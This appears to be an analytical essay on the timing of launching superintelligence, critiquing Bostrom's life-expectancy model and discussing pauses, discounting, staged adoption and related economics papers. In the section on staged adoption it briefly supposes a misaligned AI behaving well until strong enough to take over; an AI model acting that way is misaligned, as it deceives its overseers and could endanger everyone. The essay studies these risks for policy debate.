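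### How long to wait

People could also launch later, when the risk is lower. Suppose safety research cuts the extinction risk p by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting raises life expectancy as long as

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year. With Bostrom's death rates, the right side is then 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, people should wait about eight months for it to reach 19.

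| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 16.9 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

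Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a misprint that a reader reported in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The best wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate to slow pace. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during a one-year wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its level that year, to 49.5 percent, a person's chance of living to see a successful launch drops from 50 to 49.3 percent, so waiting does harm. If the risk falls by 10 percent, to 45 percent, that chance rises to 53.6 percent, and several more years of waiting will raise it further. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, waiting helps enormously, but after two years hardly any risk is left to remove.

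### How much the assumptions matter

The next table starts from a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The first four rows are Bostrom's results, and the last two use the same formula with different numbers.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| Same discounting, and life after launch twice as good | No wait |
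| Same again, but each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years |
| Basic model, but life expectancy after launch is 60 years | 11 years |
| Basic model, but with today's actual death rate | About 11 years |

Discounting future years favours waiting because it reduces the gain from a longer life after launch. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33 years, and one of 40 counts as 18. If safety never improved, this would lower the highest risk worth taking from 97 to 44 percent. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, since waiting postpones that better life. Still, even if life after launch were infinitely good, it would be worth waiting while the risk was above 34 percent and falling by 10 percent a year.

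Bostrom allows for the diminishing value of extra years by using a γ of 0.26, based on health surveys. (Here γ applies to length of life, not consumption.) This correction is mild, since somebody with that γ would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, measured in discounted, quality-adjusted years. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50 percent chance of death for the same gain, and many would surely refuse a 40 percent chance.

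The last two rows of the table give more reason to doubt the short waits. A gain of 20 years is much closer to the forecasting panel's estimates for rapid AI progress than a gain of 1,360 years is. The model's death rate is also too high for the near future. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Their death rate would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still much longer than eight months.

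People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. If the risk is 30 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about eight years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* points out that many Western politicians are old, which gives them a personal reason to hurry.

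### What the model leaves out

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In his simple model, as in Jones's, a 97 percent chance of extinction then counts the same as killing 97 percent of people. In Bostrom's case, the killing would let the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call such a massacre monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse.

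Bostrom has replied that the 97 percent threshold shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance. That is a fair answer about the simplest model, but the more cautious versions also recommend launching at high risk. When the model includes discounting, a better life and diminishing value, a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year is still 21 percent at the best launch date, which amounts to 1.7 billion expected deaths.

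Leaving out future people also makes a large difference. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the eight-month wait, assuming people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations, and got 11 years. By then the extinction risk would have fallen from 19 to about 6 percent, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

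Other commenters doubted that most people care much about distant generations. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But people can have small families and still want humanity to continue, and even a modest concern for the future changes the result of this calculation.

Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view is one part of a more plausible moral position, and that studying the parts separately is useful. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the stated restriction to existing people a deniability clause and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first. Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't fully hold, so the method is defensible. But Bostrom's conclusion calls surgery the right analogy without repeating that the analogy applies only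 on the person-affecting view, and policymakers could easily miss that restriction.

Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In the comments, Jan Kulveit, who has worked on gradual disempowerment, mentions that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, because love for children is a reason to wait and love for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. That may be right, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive.

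Häggström suspects, without survey evidence, that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and argues that launching advanced AI should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

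Bostrom admits that life extension without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, but the model barely covers it. If we knew that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. Bostrom calculates waiting times for a world where death rates have already fallen, but never estimates how likely that is. When asked about this, he said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Even a moderate chance of a breakthrough should matter to a 30-year-old, who would benefit if it came at any time in the next few decades.

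Finally, the model gives a failed launch a value of zero, but some failures could be worse than death. A commenter suggested that AI might obey a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures left people alive for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the 97 percent threshold would fall to 65 percent. Failure could also be less bad than the model assumes because, as Bostrom notes, misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

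### If future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the same trade-off but counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity could one day settle a large part of the universe, every second of delay would lose more than 100 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1 percent of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view safety matters far more than speed, although Bostrom gave speed more weight for those who count only existing people.

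This doesn't mean humanity should wait forever. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a delay lowers the total risk only if the danger from AI is large compared with the others. Suppose other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which a successful launch would end. If only humanity's survival mattered, people should wait until another year of safety research would cut the risk from AI by less than about 0.1 percentage points. If that risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it would take 29 years to reach that point, and the risk from AI would then be just under 1 percent. The wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months.

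*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, 2024) shows that making all progress happen earlier, not only progress in AI, helps if humanity's end date is fixed but loses value if the end also comes sooner. Ord notes that an asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast people progressed, but a deadly invention would arrive earlier.

Because nobody knows which kind of end is coming, both possibilities need some weight. If v₀ is the value of a year now, v_τ the value of the final year and P the probability that the end date is fixed, moving progress forward by a year has an expected value of

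P · v_τ − v₀

If the final year would be ten times as good as this one, advancing progress is worthwhile when P is above 10 percent. That condition is fairly easy to meet, and Ord calls this a promising way to defend faster progress. But if life later levels off at only twice today's quality, P has to be above 50 percent.

Delaying AI alone could leave people better prepared for its arrival if they continued to improve medicine, computer security and political institutions in the meantime. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. The same reasoning counts against a pause that also held back protective technologies or caused a long recession.

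### Learning before adopting widely

Advanced AI could be used in a few places first instead of launching everywhere on one date. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster happens, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot, so adopting it everywhere at once could make the damage permanent.

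In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, because it looks safer as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and that dangerous AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After ten years without one, the chance that AI is dangerous has fallen to 8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that brings faster growth should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the possible damage grows along with productivity, a more powerful technology can do more harm before people learn that it is dangerous.

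This is a strong argument for trying AI in, say, customer service before air traffic control. It is weaker when the risk is extinction, because people can't learn from a disaster that kills them all. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so ten years without trouble would be less reassuring than in the example.

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds the possibility of a pause to Jones's model of growth and extinction risk. Like Jones's fuller version, it also allows for 2 percent growth without AI. This cuts the best period for using AI from 37 years to 15 in the case that changes most, and to zero in another.

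Houlden then considers pausing for six months before using an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year but has a 1 percent yearly extinction risk. If the pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, it reduces welfare in most of the cases tested, because people wait longer for growth. It raises welfare only when extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is about 3.3 percent of the discounted value of the future, and typical losses are around 0.4 percent.

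When people can choose the length of the pause, the best pause in the original results is often zero, though in some cases it lasts 5 or 13 years. The zeros are unreliable because, as Houlden reported in August 2025, the code had found local rather than global optima. It stopped at a choice that was better than slightly different ones, without checking whether a very different one was better still. With corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the published table has none. All these versions also assume that a pause automatically makes AI safer, but in practice somebody has to pay for the research.

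### Delaying development or delaying deployment

People could delay developing highly capable AI, or develop it and delay deploying it widely. Bostrom favours fast development followed by a short delay before deployment, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work.

In his more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after such a system exists, then at 25 percent for a year, at 5 percent for five years and at 2 percent after that. The risk therefore falls by 48 percent in the first 16 months, and by only another 12 percent of the original amount over the next five years. If the risk is 20 or 50 percent when the system is ready, the best pause in this model is 16 months. The best pause is under four months if the risk is 5 percent, and over six years if it is 80 percent.

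Safety tests would help developers decide when to end the pause. In one scenario, acting on test results raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, good results allow an earlier launch. But the tests only help if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad.

The case for hurrying development depends on the pause happening. Suppose the extinction risk would be 50 percent if highly capable AI were ready now, and ten years of ordinary safety research would reduce it by 5 percent a year. At Bostrom's rates, the risk at launch would be as follows:

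| | With a 16-month pause | With no pause |
|---|---|---|
| System ready now | 26% | 50% |
| System ready in ten years | 16% | 30% |

In this example, the best choice under Bostrom's model is to reach the capability at once and then pause, accepting a risk of 26 percent instead of 16. One reason is that 22 percent of people die in the model during the ten extra years, whereas only about 8 percent would die at today's actual death rate. At that rate, and leaving aside deaths during the pause, 74 percent of people alive today could expect to survive if development were rushed and 78 percent if it took ten years. Rushing might still be better if life after launch were wonderful enough, but it would no longer save more of the people now alive.

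Developers who hurried might well skip the pause, and the risk would then be 50 percent. Bostrom himself says that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. A company that paused for 16 months would probably lose its lead. Thieves could also steal a finished system, and governments or the company's own leaders could use it secretly. If the system were misaligned, even testing it could be dangerous. Delaying development postpones these problems but gives researchers less to study.

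### How a pause could make things worse

A badly run pause could lead to deaths without making AI safer. Governments might pause too early, when researchers could learn little, and then find that voters no longer supported a pause when it mattered. New rules might create paperwork without reducing the main dangers. If only some countries stopped, development could move to less careful ones. If governments exempted military work, AI might become more secret and more useful for a coup.

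Work on chips and algorithms might also continue during a ban on training larger models. When the ban ended, developers could combine several years of improvements at once, and capabilities would jump faster than safety researchers or the public could adapt. A longer pause is therefore not always safer if it leaves work on chips and algorithms unrestricted.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that people who are young and healthy enough to prefer waiting might always be in charge, with each new group finding its own reasons for delay. Strict worldwide enforcement would make the pause harder to evade, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue and could give governments dangerous surveillance powers. If superintelligence could extend healthy life by centuries, giving it up forever would be an enormous loss.

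The size of these dangers depends on who runs the pause. A leading company can wait for its rivals to catch up without any new authority, and its pause ends by itself, but it may last only a few months. A government can make all domestic companies wait longer, though the rules may be clumsy and hard to repeal. An agreement between the United States and China to stop their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking the biggest data centres, could remove much of the pressure to race. It would need a clear end date and funding for safety research during the pause, since otherwise people would wait longer for AI's benefits and gain little safety.
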